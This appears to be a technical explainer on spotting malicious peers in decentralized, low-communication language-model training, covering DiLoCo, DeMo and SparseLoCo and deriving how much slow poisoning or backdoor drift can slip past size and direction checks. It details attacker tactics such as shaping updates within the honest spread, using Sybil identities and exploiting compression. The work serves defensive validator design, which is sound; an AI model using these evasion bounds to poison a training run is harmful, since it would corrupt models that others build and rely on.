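# Detecting malicious drift across few synchronization rounds in decentralized training

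## What do peers send in low-communication training, and how often?

In decentralized training, computers in different places, often with different owners, jointly train one machine-learning model. Each participant, or peer, trains a full copy of the model on its own hardware and its own share of the data. From time to time, the peers combine their work back into one shared model. Researchers have trained language models of up to 72 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections.

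Combining the machines' work is the bottleneck. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine computes a gradient at each step (a list with one number per parameter, which the optimizer uses to update the model) and exchanges it with all the others before the next step. This requires very fast links. The machines in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) were connected at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, while a data centre can offer up to 3.2 terabits per second. Low-communication methods either shrink the message that peers send at each step or let peers work alone for dozens or hundreds of steps and exchange only the accumulated change.

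Open participation adds a second difficulty, since anonymous peers can send anything. A validator, which may be one machine or several, has to check the updates and decide which ones enter the shared model. When peers exchange updates rarely, the validator gets few from each peer, and each one covers a long stretch of training that the validator did not observe. It is not obvious whether this favours the validator or an attacker willing to do harm slowly.

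### One round of DiLoCo

The best-known method with rare exchange is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training on many devices that keep their data to themselves. Training proceeds in rounds, and in round $t$ each of the $R$ peers does the following:

1. It copies the shared model, whose parameters are $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
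2. It trains the copy alone for $H$ inner steps on its own data, using AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Its copy ends up at $\theta_r^{(t)}$, where $r$ is the number of the peer.
3. It subtracts the end point from the starting point. The result is the pseudo-gradient, so named because it takes the place of an ordinary gradient although it sums up $H$ steps of training:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_r^{(t)}$$

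4. It sends the pseudo-gradient, and the system averages those of all peers. Any rule that turns the separate pseudo-gradients into one update is an aggregation rule, and the plain average is the simplest:

$$\bar\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared model. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum $m$ of past averages:

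$$m^{(t)} = \beta m^{(t-1)} + \bar\Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\bar\Delta^{(t)} + \beta m^{(t)}\right)$$

Douillard and colleagues chose an outer learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.7 and a momentum $\beta$ of 0.9. Momentum carries each round's averaged update into later rounds. With $\beta = 0.9$, that update has a weight of 1.9 in its own round and a total of 8.1 over all later rounds. A bad update that gets through once therefore keeps moving the model after the validator expels the peer, unless someone also removes it from the momentum.

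If the outer optimizer replaces the shared model with the average of the peers' models, the method is classical federated averaging, which most research on malicious participants studies. Federated learning usually samples devices for each round, but every DiLoCo peer takes part in every round, so a validator looking for malicious drift can follow the same peer from round to round.

Peers send only the pseudo-gradient. They keep their intermediate steps, data and AdamW state, so a validator sees only the net result of a peer's local training and has to infer whether honest training could have produced it.

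Long gaps between synchronizations do little harm to model quality. With eight peers that synchronized every 500 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for a baseline that used the same compute and synchronized at every step. Douillard and colleagues also varied $H$, the number of steps between synchronizations, from 50 to 2,000, and found that perplexity was only 2.9% higher at $H = 1000$ than at $H = 50$. These results give designers a strong reason to choose few rounds, but the comparison did not include security.

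### Compression, and what it leaves for a checker

In *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), peers instead exchange at every step but send very little. Each peer keeps a momentum buffer, a running sum of its own recent gradients, and cuts it into chunks of 64 by 64 numbers. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to each chunk and sends only the $k$ largest of the 4,096 resulting values (top-k compression). The peer then subtracts what it sent from the buffer, so that whatever it left out may be sent at a later step (error feedback). For a model with about a billion parameters and $k = 16$, each peer sent 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 in ordinary training, and scores on three benchmarks were similar.

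SparseLoCo joins the two ideas. In the method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, peers train alone for $H$ steps as in DiLoCo and then compress the pseudo-gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right), \qquad e_r^{(t)} = \beta e_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

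Here $e_r$ is the peer's error-feedback buffer, $\beta$ is its decay rate, and $Q$ rounds the chosen values to as few as two bits. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that top-k compression works badly with DiLoCo's outer momentum, and that the local buffer has much the same effect as that momentum.

In a comparison using a 512-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens of text, DeMo needed 2,445 exchanges of 10 or 40 megabytes each, depending on the setting. DiLoCo with $H = 15$ needed 163 exchanges of 512 megabytes, and SparseLoCo needed 163 of 5 to 17 megabytes.

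Compression makes a peer's message harder to check in at least two ways. First, most entries of the message are zero, and two honest peers can send different entries, so a comparison of their updates relies on the entries that both sent. Second, the message mixes the current round's work with unsent changes from earlier rounds, which the peer keeps in a buffer. With $\beta = 0.95$, the value that Sarfi and colleagues recommend, a change that a peer never sends still has about 60% of its weight in the buffer ten rounds later. A validator who repeated all of a peer's inner steps exactly would get $\Delta_r$, but could not reproduce the message without the buffer, which stays on the peer's machine.

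*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) splits the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn. With $H = 100$ and two fragments, peers send the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. A validator receives messages from each peer twice as often, but each message covers only part of the model, so the validator can still inspect any given parameter only once every 100 steps.

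### Counting the rounds

A run of $T$ rounds with $H$ inner steps each takes $N = T \times H$ steps in total. DiLoCo's main experiment ran 128 rounds of 500 steps, or 64,000 steps, after 24,000 steps of ordinary pretraining. The same 64,000 steps would take 1,280 rounds at $H = 50$ and 32 rounds at $H = 2000$.

Real runs over the internet have synchronized more often. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used $H = 100$. Jaghouar and colleagues put step 74,700 at around 80% of the way through training, which implies roughly 930 rounds in total. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo and $H = 30$. Late in the run, training had passed 110,000 inner steps, or over 3,600 rounds. The final total was probably nearer 6,200 rounds, because the last pretraining checkpoint is numbered 6,190 and the run's 1.1 trillion tokens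 fit that number only if it counts rounds.

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with DeMo over 20,000 rounds.

| Run | Method | Inner steps per round | Rounds | Peers in one average | One peer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, main experiment | DiLoCo | 500 | 128 | 8 | 12.5% |
| INTELLECT-1 | DiLoCo | 100 | about 930 | 4 to 14 | 7% to 25% |
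| Covenant-72B | SparseLoCo | 30 | about 6,200 | at most 20, mean 16.9 | about 6% |
| 1.2-billion-parameter run | DeMo | 1 | 20,000 | 15 | about 7% |

The last column gives the fraction of each peer's update that remains after averaging, assuming all peers are weighted equally. This fraction is larger in these runs than is typical in federated learning, where hundreds of devices may contribute to a round.

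The number of rounds is only an upper limit on how often a validator receives an update from a given peer, because peers come and go. At least 70 different peers contributed to Covenant-72B, so they averaged at most about 1,500 accepted updates each over the run, and a newcomer has none. But each update covers a lot of training. A Covenant-72B peer at the standard batch size processed nearly 12 million tokens in the 20-minute window between exchanges.

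### What a malicious peer may want

A malicious peer sends something other than honest work to harm or alter the model. The technical term is "Byzantine", which also covers hardware faults and software errors. To a validator, malice and faults can look alike. In runs that pay for contributions, a peer may also send bad updates by accident while trying in good faith to earn more, a case Lidin and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper.

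The crudest attack tries to wreck the model with one update. To move a plain average of $R$ peers by some amount, an attacker has to add $R$ times that amount to its own pseudo-gradient, and the averaging formula doesn't prevent this. Lidin and colleagues give the example of a pseudo-gradient so large that it disrupts the aggregation even if it is included only once, before the attacker's score can fall. Such an update can be detected by its size.

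Another attacker may want to leave the model mediocre without anyone noticing why. It can add a small push in the same direction every round. This push can be hard to detect because honest peers train on different data, so their updates also differ. Random differences partly cancel over many peers and rounds, while a constant push adds up. However, the honest peers' training works against the damage, which raises the model's error on ordinary text.

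The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger and leaves ordinary performance intact. For example, a coding model might write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Honest peers' data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it is unlikely to remove the behaviour, and testing on ordinary text is unlikely to reveal it.

Slow poisoning is harm that an attacker spreads over many rounds, in changes too small to stand out in any one of them. It is a method that can serve either of the last two aims. A backdoor need not be slow, but an attacker who fears a limit on the size of each change has good reason to build it gradually.

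If anyone may join, an attacker can register several times under false identities, called Sybils. Lidin and colleagues worried about peers who do this and upload identical pseudo-gradients to collect several payments. A saboteur can use Sybils to gain influence over the average. An attacker with five of its fifteen places controls a third of it, and each identity can send an update closer to an honest peer's.

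### Who can check what

A validator's options for dealing with malicious drift depend first on how peers share their updates. INTELLECT-1 used a ring all-reduce, in which each machine adds its own values to a running sum and passes the result to its neighbour. This gives the correct sum, but no party ever holds all the separate pseudo-gradients, so nobody can compare one peer's with the others without changing the system. This was less of a concern for INTELLECT-1 because its contributors were on an approved list.

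Updates are easiest to check when every peer sends them to a central server, which can inspect each one before combining them, but everybody then has to trust the server. Most federated learning defences assume this layout.

In Covenant-72B and the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each peer uploaded its compressed update to its own online folder, where every other peer could read it. The validator scored some of the updates and announced which ones counted, and the peers downloaded those and computed the average themselves. Any peer with spare hardware could have repeated the validator's comparisons.

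Once the separate updates are visible, a validator has a handful of things to measure. It can compare their sizes, or norms. It can compute the cosine similarity of two updates $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how far they point the same way, whatever their size. It can train for a while on data it trusts and use the result as a trusted reference update against which to hold the others. It can also apply one peer's update on trial and measure the change in the model's error on held data, the trial loss. Results from past rounds can feed a reputation, a score by which the validator weights or excludes a peer.

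All of these tests can also exclude an honest peer by mistake. A single false exclusion may do little harm. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped each peer's update half of the time, and perplexity rose by only 2.1% in the harder of their two data settings. Permanently expelling an honest peer does more harm, since the run loses all its later work.

Lidin and colleagues note that when updates sit in public storage, a peer can copy another's upload and post it as its own before the round closes. With the same access, a malicious peer can read the honest updates before posting its own, measure how much they differ that round, and shift its update by an amount within that range.

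## Does rare exchange hide slow poisoning or expose it?

When peers exchange updates rarely, a malicious peer can push the model further in each update without being detected, but less far over a whole run. This holds if honest peers differ from one another only by chance. If they also differ in lasting ways, such as training on different kinds of text, much of that protection disappears. Both claims rest on a short, unpublished derivation that uses a simple model of one peer pushing in one direction. The few existing measurements of pseudo-gradients support parts of it.

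### When honest peers differ only by chance

Each update can be reduced to a single number by measuring how far it moves the model along one direction in parameter space, such as the direction a suspected backdoor would move it. A validator rarely knows this direction in advance, which helps the attacker a great deal, but assuming it is known makes the effect of $H$ easier to see.

In each inner step, an honest peer's copy moves along this direction by an amount that all honest peers have in common, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise comes from the random batch of text that the peer happens to train on. If the noise in one step is independent of the noise in the next, the variances add up, and after $H$ steps the honest spread is

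$$s_H = \sigma\sqrt{H}$$

Suppose the validator judges each round by itself and rejects any update that lies more than $z$ spreads from the honest average. An attacker can train honestly, add a shift of up to $z\sigma\sqrt{H}$ and still pass. A run of $N$ steps has $N/H$ rounds, so over the whole run the attacker can add

$$\frac{N}{H}\cdot z\sigma\sqrt{H} = \frac{z\sigma N}{\sqrt{H}}$$

Going from $H = 1$ to $H = 500$ makes each hidden shift about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ times larger and their sum about 22 times smaller. Honest noise partly cancels within a round, before the validator checks the update, but a push that always points the same way accumulates.

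Averaging over $R$ peers divides every shift by $R$, and DiLoCo's outer optimizer then multiplies it by about 7 in total (the learning rate of 0.7 times a momentum weight of 10). Neither factor depends on $H$, so they don't change the comparison.

Rare exchange allows a larger shift per round, which helps an attacker who can only stay for a few rounds. Ten rounds at $H = 500$ allow a total hidden shift of $224\,z\sigma$, against $10\,z\sigma$ at $H = 1$. But ten rounds at $H = 500$ last 5,000 steps, and over 5,000 steps at $H = 1$ the attacker could hide $5{,}000\,z\sigma$.

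One might think that the single shift also matters more if honest training quickly undoes the damage, since the attacker then gains little from adding shifts up. The model can include this. Suppose honest training removes a small fraction $k$ of any displacement along the direction in each step. The same pull holds the honest copies together, so their spread is only $\sigma\sqrt{(1-e^{-2kH})/2k}$. A fraction $e^{-kH}$ of each old shift survives a round, and the surviving shifts form a geometric series. With plain averaging, the displacement of the shared model just after a round settles at

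$$\frac{z\sigma}{R\sqrt{2k}}\,\sqrt{\coth\!\left(\frac{kH}{2}\right)}$$

The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, falls towards 1 as $kH$ grows, so lengthening the rounds reduces the lasting displacement by less and less. With $k = 0.001$, raising $H$ from 1 to 500 reduces it 22-fold, and raising $H$ to 2000 reduces it by a further factor of 1.8. For a backdoor, which ordinary text hardly affects, $k$ is close to zero and the simple sum applies.

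### A constant push and a validator that keeps records

So far the attacker has adapted to $H$ by using its full allowance in every round. Now let it add a constant bias $b$ per step. In one round, the bias moves its update by $bH$, which is $(b/\sigma)\sqrt{H}$ honest spreads. If the validator adds up the results of independent rounds, the total stands out more clearly by the square root of the number of rounds:

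$$\frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{H}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N}{H}} = \frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{N}$$

The attacker's total deviation, measured in standard deviations of honest noise, does not depend on $H$, the number of local steps between synchronizations. Suppose the attacker adds a bias of 2% of the noise at each step, $b = 0.02\sigma$. This shifts each update by 0.02 standard deviations at $H = 1$ and by 0.45 at $H = 500$, and neither shift would attract attention in a single round. After 64,000 steps, the length of DiLoCo's main experiment, the attacker's total is 5.1 standard deviations from what an honest peer would produce in both cases.

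The validator can't reach a verdict before a round ends, so at $H = 500$ it learns nothing for 500 steps at a time. This delay is less harmful than it may seem, because the peer's work enters the shared model only at the end of the round, when the validator can still reject it. How many rounds a reliable verdict takes depends on how many false accusations a run can tolerate.

A validator that keeps a running sum, and rejects a peer once the sum is $z$ standard deviations out, limits the attacker's total drift to $z\sigma\sqrt{N}$ at any $H$. With $z = 3$ and 64,000 steps, this is about 760σ. A validator that judges each round separately, also with $z = 3$, allows 192,000σ at $H = 1$ and about 8,600σ at $H = 500$. Long rounds help this second validator a lot because each round already adds up many steps, but they don't help a validator that already sums over rounds.

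### When honest peers differ persistently

Honest peers may also differ in ways that don't average out. One may train on legal texts and another on code, or one may use a slightly higher learning rate. In the model, each honest peer then has its own fixed offset per step, and these offsets have standard deviation $\tau$ across peers. Over $H$ steps an offset adds up in proportion to $H$, and the honest spread becomes

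$$s_H = \sqrt{\sigma^2 H + \tau^2 H^2}$$

Noise dominates in rounds shorter than $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ steps. In much longer rounds, the spread is close to $\tau H$. The attacker's total under one-round tests is now

$$z N\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{H} + \tau^2}$$

which never falls below $z\tau N$, however rare the exchange. The table gives both cases for 64,000 steps, with $\tau = 0.05\sigma$ as an arbitrary example of a small lasting difference. All shifts are in units of $z\sigma$.

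| $H$ | Rounds | Largest hidden shift, $\tau = 0$ | Sum over the run, $\tau = 0$ | Largest hidden shift, $\tau = 0.05\sigma$ | Sum over the run, $\tau = 0.05\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 1 | 64,000 | 1 | 64,100 |
| 50 | 1,280 | 7.1 | 9,050 | 7.5 | 9,600 |
| 500 | 128 | 22.4 | 2,860 | 33.5 | 4,290 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 44.7 | 1,430 | 109.5 | 3,510 |

Raising $H$ from 500 to 2000 halves the sum when there are no lasting differences. Lasting differences limit the drop to 18% and keep the sum from going below 3,200. If $\tau$ is as large as $\sigma$, the sum falls only from 90,500 at $H = 1$ to 64,100 at $H = 500$.

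Keeping records also stops working, because honest offsets accumulate too. After $N$ steps, a constant bias has moved the attacker by $bN$, and an ordinary offset has moved an honest peer by about $\tau N$. The ratio is $b/\tau$ however long the validator waits. In the earlier example, with $b = 0.02\sigma$, the attacker's total after 64,000 steps was 5.1 standard deviations from the honest mean. With $\tau = 0.05\sigma$, it is only 0.4 standard deviations away, and the attacker looks like an honest peer with slightly unusual data. The validator could remove the offset by comparing a peer with its own past, but this fails if the peer has been adding the bias since its first round.

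If the offsets come from the data, the organizers can deal the data out afresh every round. Each peer then gets a new random offset each time, and the offsets do average out over rounds. The evidence against a constant push becomes

$$\frac{b\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2 H}}$$

This grows with $N$ again, but it shrinks as rounds get longer. In the running example, the attacker's total is 5.1 standard deviations out at $H = 1$, 3.4 at $H = 500$ and 2.1 at $H = 2000$. Here rare exchange does hide a slow attacker, even from a validator that keeps perfect records. Reassigning data among peers is also impossible if they hold private data, and it does not address differences in hardware or settings.

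### How alike are honest pseudo-gradients?

In an appendix to the DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the pseudo-gradients of eight honest peers for $H$ = 250, 500 and 1,000. They split the text among the peers at random in one setting, and gave each peer its own cluster of similar documents in the other.

Similarity was higher with longer rounds in both settings. They thought this perhaps unintuitive, since peers that train alone for longer have more time to drift apart, and they surmised that longer local training averages out the noise so that the copies head in a similar general direction. The model above leads to the same result. Let $m$ be the length of the shared progress per step, and let $S^2$ and $Q^2$ be the total variances of the noise and of the lasting offsets over all parameters. The cosine similarity of two honest updates is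 then roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{m^2 H}{m^2 H + S^2 + Q^2 H}$$

This rises as $H$ grows whether or not there are lasting offsets, towards 1 without them and towards $m^2/(m^2+Q^2)$ with them. The measured rise therefore supports the idea that noise cancels within a round, but it doesn't show whether any lasting offsets are small.

Douillard and colleagues found that with the random split, all pairs of peers had about equally similar updates, and the similarity rose towards the end of training as the learning rate fell to zero. With clustered text, the updates were less alike and their similarity varied much more between pairs. At the end of training this variation increased, but the similarity did not. Going from four clustered peers to eight made the updates less similar still. With clustered text, the length of the averaged update also shrank with the square root of the number of peers.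 Averages of unrelated vectors shrink in this way, so these peers' updates probably had little in common. A validator that relies on honest peers agreeing would have trouble with such a run, although the model trained well.

Similarity between copies can rise with $H$ even as their absolute spread grows, because in the model the spread grows with $\sqrt{H}$ while the shared progress grows with $H$. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) describes how copies diverge further as $H$ grows, so that their average is less aligned with what frequently synchronized training would produce.

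A validator can work out both the size of the updates and their agreement from the updates alone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, use two numbers for this. With $R$ peers, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they are

$$D = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert\Delta_r\rVert^2, \qquad C = \frac{R\,\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2}{D}$$

$D$ is the mean squared length of the updates. $C$ is 1 if updates of equal length are unrelated, and $R$, the number of peers, if they are identical. The mean squared distance of the peers from their average is exactly $D(1 - C/R)$. He and colleagues compare $D$ and $C$ with their usual values earlier in the same run to decide when peers can safely train alone for longer. In their main test, with eight peers and 50,000 steps, this cut the number of exchanges from 100 to 73, and the final loss was slightly lower than DiLoCo's.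 They did not test malicious peers, and a group average like this can show that something is wrong but not which peer is responsible.

Their method also shows that $H$ can vary during a run. So can $\sigma$, because a peer's updates scale with the inner learning rate and shrink as it decays. An attacker whose limit depends on the current honest spread therefore has more room early in a run than late. One of the schedules that He and colleagues compare lengthens rounds in proportion to $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\sigma$ is proportional to $\eta$, the honest spread of a round, $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, then stays constant while synchronization becomes less frequent.

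### The inner optimizer changes the spread

The $\sqrt{H}$ rule assumes that the noise in different steps is independent. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, write out the general case. If $\Delta_{r,h}$ is the movement of peer $r$ in step $h$, the covariance of its whole update is

$$C_r = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_{r,h}) + \sum_{h\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_{r,h},\Delta_{r,k})$$

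The first sum alone gives the $\sqrt{H}$ rule. The second contains the correlations between steps, and it isn't zero in practice. For example, AdamW's momentum distributes the noise of each gradient over roughly the next ten steps. In rounds much longer than that, nearly all of the noise has come through and the spread again grows with $\sqrt{H}$. The factor of 22 between $H = 1$ and $H = 500$ holds if peers at $H = 1$ send plain gradients. If they instead send their optimizer's one-step movement, which momentum has already smoothed, the attacker's total falls only about fivefold with the usual momentum setting of 0.9. Momentum makes little difference between two long intervals, such as 50 and 500.

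Belilovsky and colleagues also measured how evenly the noise spreads over directions. They started 64 copies of a 178-million-parameter model from the same checkpoint and optimizer state, and varied only the data. Their measure is 0 if the noise is equally large in every direction, and grows as the noise concentrates in a few. It fell from 35 after one step to 11 after 30 steps for AdamW, and from 3.8 to 3.3 for Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the main directions of each weight matrix. It rose from 0.43 to 2.4 for a variant of SPlus, a third optimizer.

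If the steps were independent and equally noisy, the measure would be the same after 30 steps as after one. It was not, so the noise can't have grown at the same rate in all directions. A validator that measured the spread at one value of $H$ and used a single factor to scale it to another value would misestimate the spread in some directions, at least with AdamW or SPlus.

This concentration could matter for security. Belilovsky and colleagues found that AdamW's noisiest direction had 86 to 170 times the curvature of a random direction with eight peers, and 460 to 730 times with 64. Curvature means how quickly the loss rises as the model moves. For SPlus the ratio was only about 1.5. With AdamW, a test that allows $z$ spreads in every direction therefore gives an attacker the most room in the directions where a small error does the most damage. Honest training presumably also repairs damage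 fastest there, so these directions would be more useful for keeping the model mediocre than for planting a backdoor. Belilovsky and colleagues were studying model quality, and this inference about attackers goes beyond their experiments.

The spread along any one direction is small compared with the update itself. Along the averaged update's noisiest direction, the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4% of the expected update's length for AdamW at $H = 30$, and about 0.1% for SPlus. A single peer's standard deviation is larger by the square root of the number of peers, but is still only a few percent.

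Muon may make honest peers agree more closely. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced AdamW with Muon inside DiLoCo, and according to Belilovsky and colleagues, its pseudo-gradients stayed more consistent in direction as the number of peers grew. The two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation. The advantage depends on $H$. With 64 peers and $H = 30$, Muon ended with a lower loss than AdamW (3.099 against 3.208), but with single-step rounds it did worse (3.417 against 3.157). If closer agreement between honest peers does narrow the spread, the choice of inner optimizer also affects how much an attacker can hide.

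In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a 550-million-parameter model with eight honest peers, using $H = 100$ in pretraining. Training was stable, but after fine-tuning the model scored 0.0157 on a combined chat benchmark, against 0.1190 for the ordinary baseline. Returning to ordinary training after pretraining did not restore performance. They suspect that the peers' internal representations drifted apart, but they did not measure the similarity of the updates, and the DiLoCo model also had a clearly higher pretraining loss. If honest divergence can do damage like this, a validator can't conclude from a weak final model that anyone attacked the run.

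### Compression and unequal work

Compression makes honest updates look less alike than they are. Suppose two peers each keep a random fraction $f$ of their values. Only a fraction $f^2$ of the entries survives in both updates, while the product of the two updates' lengths shrinks to about $f$ times its original value, so a cosine similarity of $c$ becomes about $f \cdot c$. With 16 values kept out of 4,096, the DeMo setting described earlier, a similarity of 0.5 would drop to about 0.002. The actual drop is smaller because real peers keep their largest values, which overlap more than random ones. But a threshold for "too different" tuned on uncompressed updates would still be useless.

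Error feedback also changes when values arrive. A peer that sends a given entry only once in ten rounds sends the changes it has saved up (about eight rounds' worth, if the buffer decays by 5% a round). For that entry, the rounds are in effect ten times longer, with mostly zeros and an occasional large value. An attacker can exploit this by sending a value as large as an honest peer's occasional one in every round. If an honest peer sends the entry once in $n$ rounds, and the validator only checks whether nonzero values have a normal size, the attacker's total is about $\sqrt{n}$ times what it would be without compression. The validator has to track how often each peer sends an entry as well as how large it is.

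Designers still have good reasons to compress. When Douillard and colleagues pruned half of the values in each pseudo-gradient, perplexity rose by only 0.39%, and when they pruned three quarters, it rose by 1.66%. Horoi and colleagues had less success with two pruning methods from the model-merging literature. At $H = 30$, these matched plain averaging only when they removed a tenth of the values, and they got steadily worse as they removed more.

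Peers may also do different amounts of work per round. *GASLoC*, the method in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), lets peers with slow connections take a different number of local steps. If one peer takes four times as many steps as another, its shared progress is about four times as large and its noise about twice as large. Dividing each update by its number of steps makes the shared progress comparable but leaves the peer that took fewer steps with twice the noise. Dividing by the square root of the number of steps equalizes the noise but not the progress. So a validator needs a separate expected spread for each amount of work, and a peer that falsely reports little work could get a wider tolerance. Smaller batches have a similar effect because they make gradients noisier.

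Updates are also harder to check in the sparsest versions of GASLoC, where each peer exchanges with only one or two randomly chosen others per round. One or two updates are too few to estimate how much honest updates vary.

Unequal data also gives some peers more influence. In the clustered setting, Douillard and colleagues weighted each peer's pseudo-gradient by the number of examples in that peer's share. The shares were fairly equal with four peers but sometimes very unequal with 64. A malicious peer that has a large share, or can overstate its share, moves the model further with the same hidden shift.

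### Which case do real runs resemble?

This depends on whether one looks at a single round or the whole run. In a single round, lasting differences between peers matter only if $\tau$ exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt{H}$. That threshold is 18% of the per-step noise for Covenant-72B ($H = 30$) and 10% for INTELLECT-1 ($H = 100$). Differences that large seem unlikely if peers draw random text from the same collection, so within a round such runs should resemble the first case, where chance noise sets the spread and long rounds reduce what a slow attacker can hide from one-round tests.

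The threshold is far lower over a whole run. An average contributor to Covenant-72B made at most about 1,500 accepted updates, or 45,000 steps. Over that many steps, a lasting difference of only 0.5% of the per-step noise becomes as large as the accumulated noise, and above that level waiting longer helps little. Peers in open runs could plausibly differ by this much, since they use different hardware and may change their settings to earn more. Runs that leave peers with their own private data, as federated learning does, are in the second case from the start. They probably resemble DiLoCo's clustered setting, where honest peers already differed a lot.

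All of this remains a guess until someone measures $\sigma$ and $\tau$ on the updates of a real open run, because the measurements above come from laboratory runs with at most a few hundred million parameters.

### Has anyone tested this directly?

A brief search of arXiv found no study that varied $H$ and measured how well a validator caught malicious peers, though one may exist. The studies that did vary $H$, including the original DiLoCo experiments, examined model quality with only honest peers. The GASLoC paper compares its method with DiLoCo at several intervals. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) compares outer optimizers at $H = 8$ and $H = 30$ on a 10-million-parameter model. It states that shorter rounds give noisier pseudo-gradients but doesn't measure the noise. That statement agrees with the $\sqrt{H}$ rule if "noisier" means relative to the shared progress.

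A direct test could use a small model. It would vary $H$ while keeping the total number of steps and the share of falsely accused honest peers fixed, and record how far the attacker moves the model before the validator excludes the attacker. It would need both an attacker that adjusts its push to $H$ and one that pushes at a constant rate, because the derivation gives different answers for the two. It would also need both randomly split and clustered data.

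## What can tests of size and direction catch in a single round?

In a single round, a validator can measure the size of each update and how closely its direction matches the others. These tests stop an update that would wreck the model immediately. They do much less against an attacker who shapes the update to look normal, and such an attacker has more room to deviate as the number of parameters grows.

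### Tests of size

Let $M$ be the median length of the updates in a round. The median is a better yardstick than the mean, because a single attacker can make the mean length as large as it likes. The validator can reject any update longer than some multiple $\kappa M$. It can also clip the update, which shortens it to the limit and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_r \;\to\; \Delta_r\cdot\min\left(1,\;\frac{\kappa M}{\lVert\Delta_r\rVert}\right)$$

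Or it can rescale every update to length $M$, an approach that Covenant-72B used.

Suppose five peers send updates of length 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 50. The median is 10.1, so with $\kappa = 1.5$ the validator rejects any update longer than 15.15, including the fifth. Suppose also that the four honest updates point the same way and the fifth points in the opposite direction. A plain average of all five would move the model 1.96 in the wrong direction. If the validator instead clips longer updates to the median length ($\kappa = 1$), the average moves the model 5.98 in the right direction, about 60% as far as the average of the honest updates alone.

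Unlike clipping, rescaling also lengthens short updates, so a peer that did almost no work gets the same weight as one that trained for the whole round.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a simple argument for clipping. If no honest update is longer than $\rho$ and the validator clips every update to a maximum length of $\rho$, the honest updates pass unchanged, and a malicious fraction $\delta$ of the peers can move the average by at most $\delta\rho$. But the attacker can move it the full $\delta\rho$ in any direction, and do so again in the next round.

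With eight peers and one attacker, the attacker's share of the average, $\delta\rho$, is 12.5% of an honest update's length. Honest updates partly cancel when the validator averages them, which makes the attacker's share larger relative to their combined contribution. If the honest updates were orthogonal, as may nearly have been the case in DiLoCo's clustered setting, the seven of them would contribute only $\sqrt{7}\rho/8 \approx 0.33\rho$ to the average, and the attacker's share would be 38% as long.

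### Tests of direction

The cosine test compares each update with a reference $G$ and rejects it if $\cos(\Delta_r, G)$ is too low. The reference can be the mean of the other peers' updates, or the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median separately for every parameter $i$:

$$G = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{j\neq r}\Delta_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad [G]_i = \mathrm{median}\big([\Delta_1]_i,\dots,[\Delta_R]_i\big)$$

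The result of a direction test depends on the reference that each update is compared with. Suppose a model has two parameters, three honest peers send $(4,1)$, $(4,-1)$ and $(5,0)$, and an attacker sends $(-20,0)$. The mean of all four is $(-1.75,0)$, so the honest peers have cosines of about -1 with it and the attacker has exactly 1. If the validator leaves each peer's own update out of the mean, all four have negative cosines and fail. The coordinate-wise median is $(4,0)$, which gives the honest peers cosines of 0.97 or more and the attacker -1. Scaling all four updates to the same length before averaging would also fix the problem, so it makes sense to run a size test first.

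The validator can also compare peers pair by pair, but then the noise in both updates lowers their similarity. If honest updates have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1, each has a similarity of about 0.21 with the mean of seven others, because averaging removes part of the noise. The next section covers trusted reference updates, which avoid relying on the group.

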